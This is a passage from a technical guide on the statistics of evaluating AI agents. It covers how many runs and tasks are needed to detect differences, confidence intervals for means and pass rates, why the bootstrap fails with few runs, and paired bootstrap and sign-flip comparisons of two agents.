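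The ICC is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how large the error is. Mustahsan and colleagues call GPT-4o's single-run results on GAIA's hardest level "essentially unreliable" and describe GPT-5, with an ICC of 0.629, as far more consistent. But the variances in their table imply a within-task variance of about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's overall score therefore varied less from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with about 6 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's ICC was low because it failed nearly every question, which left little variance between tasks.

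For the same reason, their advice to trust an accuracy gain only if the ICC also improves is a poor rule. On FRAMES, GPT-5 scored 77.3% with an ICC of 0.496, while GPT-4o with web search scored 63.5% with an ICC of 0.735. With 64 attempts per question, the accuracy gap is about 20 standard errors for a claim about those 50 questions, but only about 1.9 for a claim about similar questions in general, before any gain from pairing. The number of questions limits the second claim, and a higher ICC would not have changed that. A team planning a study should use *B* and *W* directly and treat the ICC as a quick guide to whether more runs will help.

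### How many runs detect a difference

A sample-size calculation starts with the smallest difference that would change the decision. Suppose a new agent costs $0.50 more per task than the old one, and each extra task it solves saves $25 of an engineer's time. The new agent pays for itself if its success rate is at least 2 percentage points higher, so that is the smallest difference that matters.

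If both agents have a run-to-run standard deviation of σ and the team makes *N* runs of each, the difference between their means has a standard error of σ√(2/*N*). The usual test, with a 5% false-positive rate, reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold, the true difference Δ must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above it, so

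Δ = 2.8 σ√(2/*N*).

Solving for the number of runs gives

*N* = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 16σ²/Δ².

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula to tabulate how many runs each agent needs on their 500 software tasks, for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they observed. The last column of the table replaces their normal approximation with a *t*-test, which uses a standard deviation estimated from the same runs.

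| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points | σ = 1.5 points, *t*-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 | 37 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At the median standard deviation, detecting the 2-point difference that matters to the team takes nine runs of each agent, or 9,000 attempts in all. Detecting a 1-point difference would take 36,000 attempts. For the 2-point difference, lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise the number of runs per agent from nine to 14. Raising the power from 80% to 95% instead would take 15.

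The formula assumes normally distributed scores. Bjarnason and colleagues checked this for their 12 settings and found no significant departure from normality in 11. This is only mildly reassuring, because a test on ten runs can miss all but large departures.

The entries for one or two runs are the least reliable, because the formula also assumes that the team knows σ. A single run of each agent provides no information about σ. With three runs of each, the estimate of σ is often much too low, and the *t*-test compensates by requiring an observed gap of 2.78 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true difference must then be about three standard deviations, or 4.6 points when σ is 1.5. The normal formula gives 3.4 points for the same power, but the *t*-test has a power of only about 56% at that difference.

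A team can avoid most of this penalty by estimating the noise from the individual tasks, as in a pilot. If the random variation is independent across tasks, that estimate is precise enough to make the normal formula accurate even for three runs.

### How many tasks detect a difference

All of these run counts apply to a fixed task set. For the wider claim, Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks. If the true difference between the agents varies across tasks with variance *D*, and the agents have within-task variances *W*₁ and *W*₂, then 80% power requires

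*n* = 7.85 × (*D* + *W*₁/*K* + *W*₂/*K*) / Δ².

If *D* is 0.05 and both within-task variances are 0.10, as in the paired example, detecting a 5-point difference takes 785 tasks with one run of each agent per task, 367 with three runs and 220 with ten. Nine runs of each agent on the 500 software tasks can detect a 2-point difference on those tasks, but with the same *D*, they can only detect a difference of about 3.4 points for software tasks of that kind in general.

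Miller gives the example of a test with no within-task variance and a *D* of 1/9. It needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, so he concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. However, he mistakenly derives 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores. That correlation gives a *D* of 1/12, which would require 727 questions. A *D* of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third, which is within the range Anthropic reports, so his advice remains reasonable.

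When the number of tasks is fixed, the same formula gives the smallest difference that a study can detect. Miller calculates that for a test of 198 questions with noisy answers, increasing the number of runs from one to ten lowers this difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the formula, an unlimited number of runs would lower it only to about 6.6. A team that wants to detect a 3-point difference can therefore tell, before spending anything, that the test has too few questions.

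### When a random process produces the agent

These formulas are for fixed agents, but many teams want to compare methods that produce agents. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studies agent evolution, in which a program repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompts, notes or code and keeps the versions that score well, while the underlying model stays the same. The paper calls the product of one such search an artifact.

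They ran seven methods on up to six models and four benchmarks, for a total of 1,030 independent searches. They then tested each final artifact 8 or 16 times, which took more than two million attempts. This design lets them separate two variances. The evaluation noise σ² is the variance of repeated scores of one artifact. The run-to-run variance τ² is the variance in true quality between artifacts from separate searches. If a team makes *N* searches and evaluates each artifact *M* times, the standard error of a method's average score is

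√( (τ² + σ²/*M*) / *N* ).

This is the earlier formula for separately trained agents, and it has the same form as Miller's decomposition. More evaluations of one artifact shrink only the σ²/*M* term, so they cannot replace evaluating more artifacts.

In one setting, the researchers used GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts, to improve a small model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The standard deviation was 7.4 points between artifacts and 2.9 points from evaluation noise. Estimating the method's average from one artifact evaluated once therefore gives a standard error of 7.9 points. Evaluating that artifact 16 times lowers the standard error only to 7.4. Evaluating 16 artifacts once each lowers it to 2.0 with the same number of evaluations, but requires 15 more searches.

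Zeng and colleagues surveyed 171 results from nine papers on agent evolution. The proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and the middle half of the margins ran from 1.2 to 6.6 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six were averaged over more than one search. The table gives the number of searches per method needed to detect such margins with 80% power. In the first three columns of numbers, each artifact is evaluated once.

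| Benchmark | 6.6 points | 3.4 points | 1.2 points | 3.4 points, many evaluations of each artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 2 | 5 | 33 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 3 | 10 | 75 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 6 | 19 | 152 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 6 | 23 | 181 | 3 |

The lowest numbers have the same weakness as those for fixed agents. A single search cannot show how much artifacts differ, so a team would need several searches even where the table gives one.

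The last column shows that repeated evaluation can still save many searches when evaluation noise is the larger of the two variances. On Terminal-Bench, one search used about 43 million tokens, so 23 searches for each of two methods would use about two billion before any final testing. Three searches with many evaluations each would use far fewer. The formula for tasks and runs applies here too, with the tokens used by a search in place of *c*, those used by an evaluation in place of *r*, and σ²/τ² in place of *W*/*B*. If a search uses ten times as many tokens as an evaluation, the best number of evaluations per artifact is roughly eight on Terminal-Bench and three on ALFWorld.

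Zeng and colleagues also simulated results tables with one search and one evaluation for each of four methods. On Terminal-Bench, the top method in the table had the best overall average 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. On the other three benchmarks, it did so 51% to 73% of the time. The Terminal-Bench figure is low partly because the methods scored so similarly. With one model, three of the four averaged 73.5%, 72.7% and 71.9%, each with a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 points, so their order is uncertain even in the full study. A team that picked the wrong one would lose little, but such a table would not justify a paper's claim that one method is better.

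The same noise affects the search, because each round uses a small evaluation as a gate. On Terminal-Bench, the methods scored each new version once on each of 18 validation tasks. With a within-task variance of 0.10, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 10 points. When Zeng and colleagues followed two of the methods round by round, the recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points over a search. They then re-evaluated the same versions with eight attempts per task, and the change from the start of the search ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4, which suggests that the searches had mostly kept versions that scored high by chance.

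In a separate test of 100 candidate skills (written instructions for the agent), the best solved 57.5% of attempts and the average one 49.2%, so better versions were available. But in another pool of 100, a single attempt per task identified the better of two skills only 49.7% of the time. The researchers conclude that difficulty identifying improvements holds agent evolution back more than difficulty proposing them. Their evidence comes only from Terminal-Bench, and they leave open whether the conclusion holds for other kinds of task.

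### When three runs suffice

Three runs of each agent are enough to detect a difference of about three run-to-run standard deviations, even when the team has to estimate the standard deviation from those runs. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, that is a difference of about 5 points. Three runs would have clearly shown the 11-point drop that temperature 0 caused in DeepSWE-preview on one scaffold.

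Smaller differences come within reach when there are many tasks and the agents behave consistently on each of them. If the team estimates the noise from individual tasks, three runs of each agent on a fixed set can detect a difference of

Δ = 2.8 √( 2*W*/(3*n*) ).

This is 1.1 points with 2,000 tasks and a within-task variance of 0.05, but 10 points with 50 tasks and a variance of 0.10. A reader therefore can't judge whether three runs are enough without knowing the number of tasks and how noisy they are. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* ran each configuration five times on each task and still found wide confidence intervals for the average scores. About 54% of the variance among genuine attempts was run-to-run noise.

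For a wider claim about a single agent, three runs are often enough because the remaining error comes mostly from the choice of tasks. In the example with 50 tasks, going from three runs to ten takes 350 more attempts and lowers the standard error only from 6.1 to 5.7 points. Those attempts would be better used on new tasks, if the team can get them.

A difference can be large enough to detect in a few runs and still come from a fault in the evaluation rather than a better agent. Zeng and colleagues examined reported gains from agent evolution, many of them between 10 and 40 points. On SpreadsheetBench, the released scorer read spreadsheet cells without calculating their formulas, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. Adding one sentence to the original prompt, telling the agent to write values instead of formulas, raised a small model's score from 33.5% to 62.5%, close to the 64.6%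 that full evolution achieved. Across the benchmarks where the researchers found and repaired such faults, the median gain from evolution fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

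## Reporting a mean with a confidence interval

After the runs finish, the team has to report an estimate and how far off it could be. The three runs in the opening example gave a mean of 63.6% and a 95% confidence interval from 60.0% to 67.2%. Producing a mean and interval like these takes four steps.

1. Average the scores up to the unit of replication. For a claim about these 500 tasks, the unit is a complete pass through the set, so the team needs one score per pass. For a claim about tasks of this kind in general, the unit is the task, so it needs one score per task, averaged over runs. For a claim about a training method, it needs one score per trained agent.
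2. Compute the mean of those scores and its standard error.
3. Choose an interval that suits the number of units and the type of score.
4. State what the study repeated, how often, and what stayed fixed.

The same 1,500 attempts support different intervals for different claims.

| Claim | Units | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| This agent on these 500 tasks | 3 passes | 0.8 points | 60.0% to 67.2% |
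| This agent on tasks of this kind | 500 tasks | 1.8 points | 60.1% to 67.1% |
| The method that trained this agent | 1 trained agent | Unknown | None |

The two intervals are almost equal only by coincidence. Twenty more passes with the same spread would narrow the first to 0.6 points on either side of the mean and the second to 3.2. If chance affects each task independently, the team can estimate the noise from the individual tasks, which gives an interval of 62.0% to 65.2% for these 500 tasks without more runs.

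*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training methods for small language models, shows why the fourth step matters. Training on medium-difficulty mathematics problems raised one model's accuracy by 0.8 points. Over 60 seeds, the 95% interval was 0.4 to 1.1 points, but it treated the 200 test problems as fixed. The seeds came from three studies, and in each of them an interval that also allowed for the choice of problems included zero. The researchers then tested the models from the last study on 1,543 further problems, and the interval that allowed for variation in both seeds and problems ran from 0.4 to 1.2 points.

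### Three error bars from the same scores

Researchers often print a result as a mean plus or minus some number, which can be any of three quantities.

| Error bar | Length on each side | Range | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.4 points | 62.2% to 65.0% | How far single runs lie from the mean |
| Standard error | 0.8 points | 62.8% to 64.4% | How precisely the study locates the mean |
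| 95% interval | 3.6 points | 60.0% to 67.2% | Where the true mean plausibly lies |

The longest bar is more than four times as long as the shortest, so a plus-or-minus sign without a label is nearly useless. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by using brackets for intervals and a plus-or-minus sign for the standard deviation, unless they label it as a standard error.

A standard deviation computed from only three runs is a poor guide to the next run's score. If scores are normally distributed, a fourth run falls within one observed standard deviation of the observed mean 52% of the time, compared with 68% for a large sample. A 95% interval for that fourth score would extend 7.2 points on each side of the mean, twice as far as the interval for the mean itself.

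The standard deviation function in the Python library NumPy can also introduce an error, because by default it divides by *n* instead of *n* − 1. For these three scores, it returns 1.2 points instead of 1.4.

### The t interval

For a mean of *n* scores with observed standard deviation *s*, the 95% t interval is

mean ± *t* × *s*/√*n*,

where *t* comes from Student's t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier is 4.30 for three scores and falls towards 1.96 as the number grows.

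The table gives the half-width, which is the distance from the mean to either end of the interval, as a multiple of the observed standard deviation. It also shows the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true value, when a team uses 1.96 regardless of the number of runs.

| Runs | Half-width of t interval | Half-width with 1.96 | Coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.13 | 81% |
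| 5 | 1.24 | 0.88 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 92% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 94% |

With an observed standard deviation of 1.5 points, the t interval extends 3.7 points on each side after three runs, 1.9 after five, 1.1 after ten and 0.7 after twenty. Going from three runs to five halves the interval, so those two extra runs are especially worthwhile.

The t interval has exactly 95% coverage when scores are normally distributed. Moderate departures from normality reduce coverage only slightly, but rare collapses can reduce it a lot. Suppose an agent scores zero in one run out of ten and about 64% in the rest, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points among those other runs. Its true mean is 57.6%. Most sets of three runs contain no collapse, and the interval is then usually too narrow to include 57.6%, so its coverage is only about 30%.

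### Why the bootstrap fails at three runs

The bootstrap appeals to evaluators because it does not assume a normal distribution. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) describes a version in which a program draws *n* scores with replacement from the *n* observed ones, computes their mean, and repeats this 10,000 times. The standard deviation of those means is the bootstrap standard error, and the range of their middle 95% is the percentile interval.

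With three runs, there are 3³ = 27 equally likely resamples. One of them consists of the lowest run drawn three times, so the lowest possible mean has probability

1/27 = 3.7%.

With three runs, a bootstrap resample has a 1 in 27 chance (3.7%) of drawing the lowest score all three times, and the same chance of drawing only the highest. The percentile interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it keeps both extremes. The "95%" interval is therefore the observed range, 62.4% to 65.2%, which contains the mean of a symmetric distribution only 75% of the time. Even a million resamples would not fix this. The bootstrap standard error is also too small, at 0.68 points instead of 0.83, because resampling treats the three scores as the whole population.

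Singh and colleagues likewise say that their three-seed intervals describe only the observed range. In one case, an extra reward lowered accuracy by an average of 31.3 points, with a bootstrap interval of 27.5 to 35.5. The t interval for the same three seeds is 21.3 to 41.3, two and a half times as wide. Even the wider interval is far from zero, so three seeds were enough to show that the reward lowered accuracy.

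Bootstrap intervals are better with five runs but still unreliable. *RUBRIC* (2026), a study that uses five or ten seeds, notes that five scores have only 126 distinct resamples, so the real coverage of a 95% interval can differ from 95%. For normally distributed scores, it is roughly 80% to 85%. In another of Singh and colleagues' comparisons, the differences over five seeds were −3.5, 5.0, 7.0, 8.0 and 11.5 points. The bootstrap interval for the mean difference was 0.7 to 9.4, which excludes zero, but the t interval is −1.4 to 12.6, and the t-test gave a p-value of 0.089. Relying on the bootstrap alone would have meant reporting an improvement that the data don't establish.

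For six seeds, the researchers listed all 46,656 possible resamples instead of drawing them at random. This removes the randomness of resampling but cannot make up for having only six seeds. The bootstrap is much more useful when it resamples hundreds of tasks.

### Intervals for passes and failures

Some evaluations produce a count of successes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a 32-step simulated network range. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI figures in Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

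The table shows four 95% intervals for each count, along with those for an agent that never succeeds.

| Method | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2% to 58% | 30% to 90% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% | 0% to 28% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 7% to 65% | 26% to 88% | 0% to 31% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 11% to 61% | 31% to 83% | 0.2% to 28% |

The normal interval is *q* ± 1.96 √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), where *q* is the observed share of successes in *n* attempts. When every attempt fails, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, even though an agent that fails ten times may still succeed on a later attempt.

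The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from the true rate *p* and not from the observed share. It contains every *p* for which

|*q* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Solving this for *p* gives the two ends of the interval. Its centre is close to the share of successes the team would get after adding two successes and two failures to the data.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one has a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which a count at least as low has a probability of 2.5%. This guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

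The difference is large when a reliable agent is tested with few attempts. If the true success rate is 90% and the team makes ten attempts, the normal interval contains the true rate 65% of the time, the Wilson interval 93% and the Clopper-Pearson interval 99%. Wilson is a good default, but Clopper-Pearson is better when a claim must not overstate the evidence, such as when reporting how rarely a dangerous failure occurs. The Python library SciPy computes each in one line.

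AISI's two counts are compatible with no change between the versions of the model. Fisher's exact test, which compares two counts without a normal approximation, gives a p-value of 0.37. The institute would need more than 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 60%. But ten attempts were enough to show that the newer version can complete a second range, which no model had completed before. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, and even one genuine completion would have been enough to show this.

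### The dispute over normal intervals

Miller's approach is to report the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and Anthropic recommends it for benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* against using such intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They point out that specialized benchmarks are often this small because good questions are expensive to write.

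To test the intervals, they drew true pass rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval also contained it too rarely on small sets. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval came close to the stated coverage at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

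The Bayesian interval in that test starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator assumes about the pass rate before seeing results. Bowyer and colleagues used a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. Their simulation drew the true rates from the same distribution, which gave the method an advantage. A Bayesian interval with the right prior is guaranteed to have the right average coverage. When they drew the rates from other distributions, its coverage was still generally at least as good as the normal interval's.

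For larger sets, the choice of interval matters much less. The job-search company Indeed simulated a classifier with 200 inputs and five runs of each. A normal interval computed from each input's average had 94.7% coverage and a bootstrap over inputs had 95.2%, and the two were almost equally wide.

A normal interval can be unreliable even with many tasks if the pass rate is close to 0% or 100%. If an agent's true failure rate is 1%, a normal interval from one run of 500 tasks contains that rate only 87% of the time. A Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the normal one for a simple count of passes. Miller's method is more useful for partial-credit scores and for averages over several runs, where the Wilson formula does not apply.

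### Several runs of each task

All four pass/fail intervals assume that attempts are independent. Ten attempts at one network range can be independent if the claim is about that range, but they don't measure the success rate on other ranges. For a claim about tasks in general, runs of the same task are not independent.

Counting repeated runs of the same task as independent can greatly reduce a confidence interval's coverage. In the earlier example with 50 tasks and ten runs of each, a normal interval that treats all 500 attempts as independent would contain the true pass rate for tasks of that kind only 56% of the time.

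The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each task and compute the standard error from the task averages. Cluster-robust standard errors extend this to groups of unequal size. To compute them, the evaluator sums each group's deviations from the overall mean before squaring, so deviations in the same direction raise the standard error more than they would if treated as independent.

The groups can also be larger than a task. Several questions may concern the same passage of text, and several bug reports may come from the same software project. Anthropic found that accounting for such groups could more than triple the standard errors on popular tests. However, the method needs many groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, cluster-robust normal intervals still contained the true value too rarely on small sets.

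### Resampling whole tasks

The cluster bootstrap draws tasks with replacement and keeps all the runs of each task it draws. In a simulation, Indeed compared this method with three other ways of using repeated runs. The simulated classifier had a true accuracy of 70% and labelled 200 inputs five times each.

| What the bootstrap draws | Coverage | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, keeping all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
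| Inputs, then five runs of each with replacement | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Inputs, then one run of each | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| Inputs, with the five runs reduced to their most common label | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

Drawing one run per input gives an interval that is too wide, because it describes a single-run study and the estimate is a more precise average of five runs. Using each input's most common label fails completely, because a majority vote has a different accuracy from a single run.

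The hierarchical bootstrap, which draws inputs and then runs, is too wide because it counts the run-to-run noise twice. The averages for the inputs already contain that noise, and drawing the runs again adds more. In terms of the between-task variance *B*, the within-task variance *W* and *K* runs per task, it multiplies the width by about

√( 1 + (*W*/*K*)(1 − 1/*K*) / (*B* + *W*/*K*) ).

In Indeed's simulation, nearly all the variance was within inputs. The formula gives a factor of 1.31 for that case, which matches the table. With a *B* of 0.15, a *W* of 0.10 and three runs, the factor is only 1.06, so the choice between the two methods matters little on benchmarks whose tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

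*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends a hierarchical bootstrap for agents that operate ordinary software. Within each application, the bootstrap resamples scenarios, then environment settings, then attempts. According to the paper, resampling only attempts greatly understates the uncertainty because it leaves out differences between scenarios and settings. This error is much more serious than making an interval 6% too wide.

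The same mistake is worse when a study trains several agents. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) points out that a bootstrap over all the attempts divides the variance between training seeds by the number of attempts instead of the number of seeds. With 100 environments per seed and three attempts in each, this understates the training seeds' contribution to the variance of the mean by a factor of 300.

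A bootstrap resamples only the observed results, so if an agent passes all of 30 tasks, every resample is also perfect and the interval has zero width. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of reasoning settings in language models, therefore prints the counts beside rare outcomes and does not treat such an interval as an upper limit. If each task was run once, a Clopper-Pearson interval can replace the bootstrap interval. For 30 passes in 30 tasks, it allows a failure rate of up to 11.6%. For repeated measurements, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding an invented individual to the data before resampling.

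### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model accounts for variation between tasks and between runs of the same task. Each task has its own solve rate, and the number of successes on that task follows a binomial distribution. The solve rates come from a common distribution whose mean and spread are unknown. The evaluator chooses priors for the mean and spread, and a program combines them with the results to compute a posterior distribution for each. The middle 95% of the posterior distribution for the mean is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true mean if the model and the priors are right.

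The model also estimates each task's solve rate, using results from the other tasks. Suppose the average solve rate is 50% and the agent passes one task in all three of its runs. If tasks differ greatly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.6, the model estimates that task's rate at about 91%. If the correlation is 0.1, it estimates 62.5%, because three passes are then more likely to be luck. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) shows how this can help when a benchmark combines several tests and one has very few questions. The model reduces the effect of noise in the small test, whereas a plain average weights all the tests equally.

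*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at ICML 2026, compares ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap over individual items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. The first two methods, which ignore the grouping of the data, gave biased estimates and could show false differences between models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The Bayesian models were less biased on the question-answering benchmarks and the most stable on the agent benchmark, where their estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

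A hierarchical model's estimates can be stable without being accurate. The model pulls extreme results towards the average, so its estimates would move less than a plain mean even if the pull were too strong. But Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage directly on simulated questions in groups, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size. That simulation, too, drew its data from the model that the method assumed.

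When a team has several hundred tasks and the same number of runs on each, the mean of the task averages and its standard error will usually give almost the same interval as a hierarchical model, with much less work. A hierarchical model is worth the extra work when tasks are few, when some have far more runs than others, or when the data have several levels, such as attempts within tasks within software projects. The open-source package HiBayES, from the ICML study, fits such models. With few tasks, the priors can affect the result, so the team should publish them and show how the interval changes under a reasonable alternative.

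## Comparing two agents with a paired bootstrap over tasks

A team with a new agent, B, usually wants to know whether it beats the current one, A, and by how much. Comparing the two agents' separate confidence intervals is a poor way to find out, because they can overlap widely even when B did at least as well as A on every task. If both agents attempted the same tasks, the team can compute a confidence interval for the difference in their scores, which is usually much narrower.

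### Why pairing narrows the interval

A test set that happens to contain many hard tasks lowers both agents' scores and leaves the difference between them almost unchanged. Pairing takes advantage of this by subtracting A's score from B's on each task before measuring any spread. If *s*²_A and *s*²_B are the variances of the two agents' task averages over *n* tasks, the difference between their overall scores has the variance

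( *s*²_A + *s*²_B − 2 Cov(A, B) ) / *n*.

The covariance is positive when tasks that are hard for A are also hard for B. An unpaired analysis leaves it out because it treats each agent as having attempted its own random sample of tasks. If the two agents' scores have equal variances and correlation ρ, the paired variance is 1 − ρ times the unpaired variance, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it.

As Miller shows, pairing cancels only the variance that comes from shared task difficulty. The luck in A's runs is independent of the luck in B's, so both add to the variance of the difference. Averaging several runs of each task reduces this luck, so pairing then removes a larger share of the variance. In the earlier example with 50 tasks, pairing halves the variance with one run of each task and cuts it by 78% with ten.

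Pairing can also widen an interval. If one agent does well on the tasks where the other does badly, the covariance between their scores is negative, and the unpaired interval is too narrow. The paired interval is correct whether the covariance is positive or negative.

Subtracting one agent's score on a task from the other's only makes sense if both agents faced the same task. Jarmak lists what has to match, including the repository version, tool permissions, time limit and scoring. One of her planned experiments involved altering the repository before the agent received it in one arm but not in the other. The task names were the same, but she rejected the pairing because the agents would have started from different code.

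A reader who has only two published averages cannot pair them. If the authors also publish each agent's standard error and the correlation between the agents' task scores, Miller's formula recovers the paired standard error:

√( SE²_A + SE²_B − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × ρ ).

### The procedure

The paired bootstrap over tasks has five steps.

1. For each task, average A's runs and average B's runs.
2. Subtract A's average from B's, which leaves one difference per task.
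3. Draw as many tasks as the set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
4. Average the differences of the drawn tasks.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 10,000 averages are the ends of the 95% interval.

In Python, with the scores in arrays `a` and `b` that have one row per task and one column per run, this takes three lines:

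```python
d = b.mean(axis=1) - a.mean(axis=1)
draws = rng.integers(0, len(d), (10_000, len(d)))
low, high = np.percentile(d[draws].mean(axis=1), [2.5, 97.5])
```

The first step keeps runs of the same task from counting as independent. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office assistants in simulated workspaces, found an intraclass correlation of 0.48 between attempts at the same task in its pilot, so it uses the same procedure for single agents, without the subtraction.

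For a plain average over a large task set, the bootstrap is optional. The mean difference plus or minus 1.96 paired standard errors gives nearly the same interval, and Wang considers the normal approximation adequate above about 100 questions. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling or the score is complicated. The bootstrap is most useful for scores that are not averages over tasks, such as cost per solved task (total spending divided by the number of tasks solved). This score has no per-task differences to average, so the program resamples the tasks, recomputes both agents' ratios on the same draw, and subtracts one from the other.

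### Origin in machine translation

Machine translation researchers had this problem with BLEU, which measures how much a program's translation overlaps with a human one. BLEU is computed over a whole test set rather than averaged over sentences, so the textbook standard error formula doesn't apply. Koehn's *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2004) proposed drawing 1,000 virtual test sets from the sentences of the real one and scoring both systems on each. If one system scored higher on at least 95% of them, Koehn concluded that it was better.

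That rule is more lenient than the five steps above, because a 95% interval excludes zero only if one agent wins on about 97.5% of the resamples.

Koehn tested his method with 30,000 sentences, enough to establish which system was better. He then divided them into small test sets and counted how often the method reached the right conclusion. With 300 sentences, it detected a true gap of 2.0 BLEU points in 65 of 100 test sets. When the true gap was 0.5 points, it favored one system in only 13 of 100, and one of those 13 conclusions was wrong. Across all nine system pairs and all test set sizes, conclusions at the 95% level or above were correct at least 98% of the time. Wrong conclusions were more common with 100 sentences, which he suggested might be too few.

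These results show that the method rarely picks the worse system when two systems truly differ. Every pair in the experiment had a true difference, so the results do not show how often the method would declare a winner between equal systems.

### Ten tasks, four runs each

Suppose A and B each attempt ten tasks four times. The table gives the number of successes.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
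|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A solves 50% of its attempts and B solves 60%, so the difference is 10 points. The three methods give very different 95% intervals for it.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Unpaired t interval | −24 to 44 points |
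| Paired t interval | 1 to 19 points |
| Paired bootstrap | 2.5 to 17.5 points |

The unpaired interval is wide because each agent's scores range from 0% to 100% across the tasks. The paired intervals depend only on the differences between the two agents' scores on each task, which are either 0 or 25 points.

We can work out this bootstrap by hand. B did better on four of the ten tasks, so each draw has a 40% chance of picking one of those four, which adds 2.5 points to the average. B has no lead in a resample only if all ten draws miss those tasks, which has probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Doubling this to cover both directions gives a bootstrap p-value of about 0.012, which looks like strong evidence that B is better.

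### The sign-flip test

The sign-flip test is a more careful check of this. If the two agents were equally good, swapping their labels on any task wouldn't matter, so each task's difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test goes through every combination of signs and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed average.

In the example, six differences are zero, so flipping their signs changes nothing. All the evidence for B comes from the other four tasks. Their differences have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of signs, all equally likely under the null hypothesis, and only two of those, all positive and all negative, are as extreme as the observed result. The p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, about ten times the bootstrap's.

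The bootstrap overstates certainty because it resamples the ten observed differences as if they were the whole population of tasks. A did better on none of the ten, so no resample includes a task where it does, although such tasks may well exist. The bootstrap interval is also too narrow for small samples in general. With normally distributed differences, the percentile interval is about 18% narrower than the t interval at ten tasks, 9% at 20 and 3% at 50. At ten tasks, it contains the true difference about 90% of the time instead of 95%. Jarmak cites a similar result from reinforcement learning, where a bootstrap with fewer than ten runs had a false-positive rate of about 10% instead of 5%.

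The two methods usually agree on large test sets. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post on machine translation, notes that the paired bootstrap and approximate randomization (a sign-flip test on a random sample of the combinations) appear to lead to the same conclusions in that field. Machine translation test sets have hundreds or thousands of sentences.

The smallest two-sided p-value the sign-flip test can give is 2/2ᵐ, where *m* is the number of pairs with a non-zero difference.

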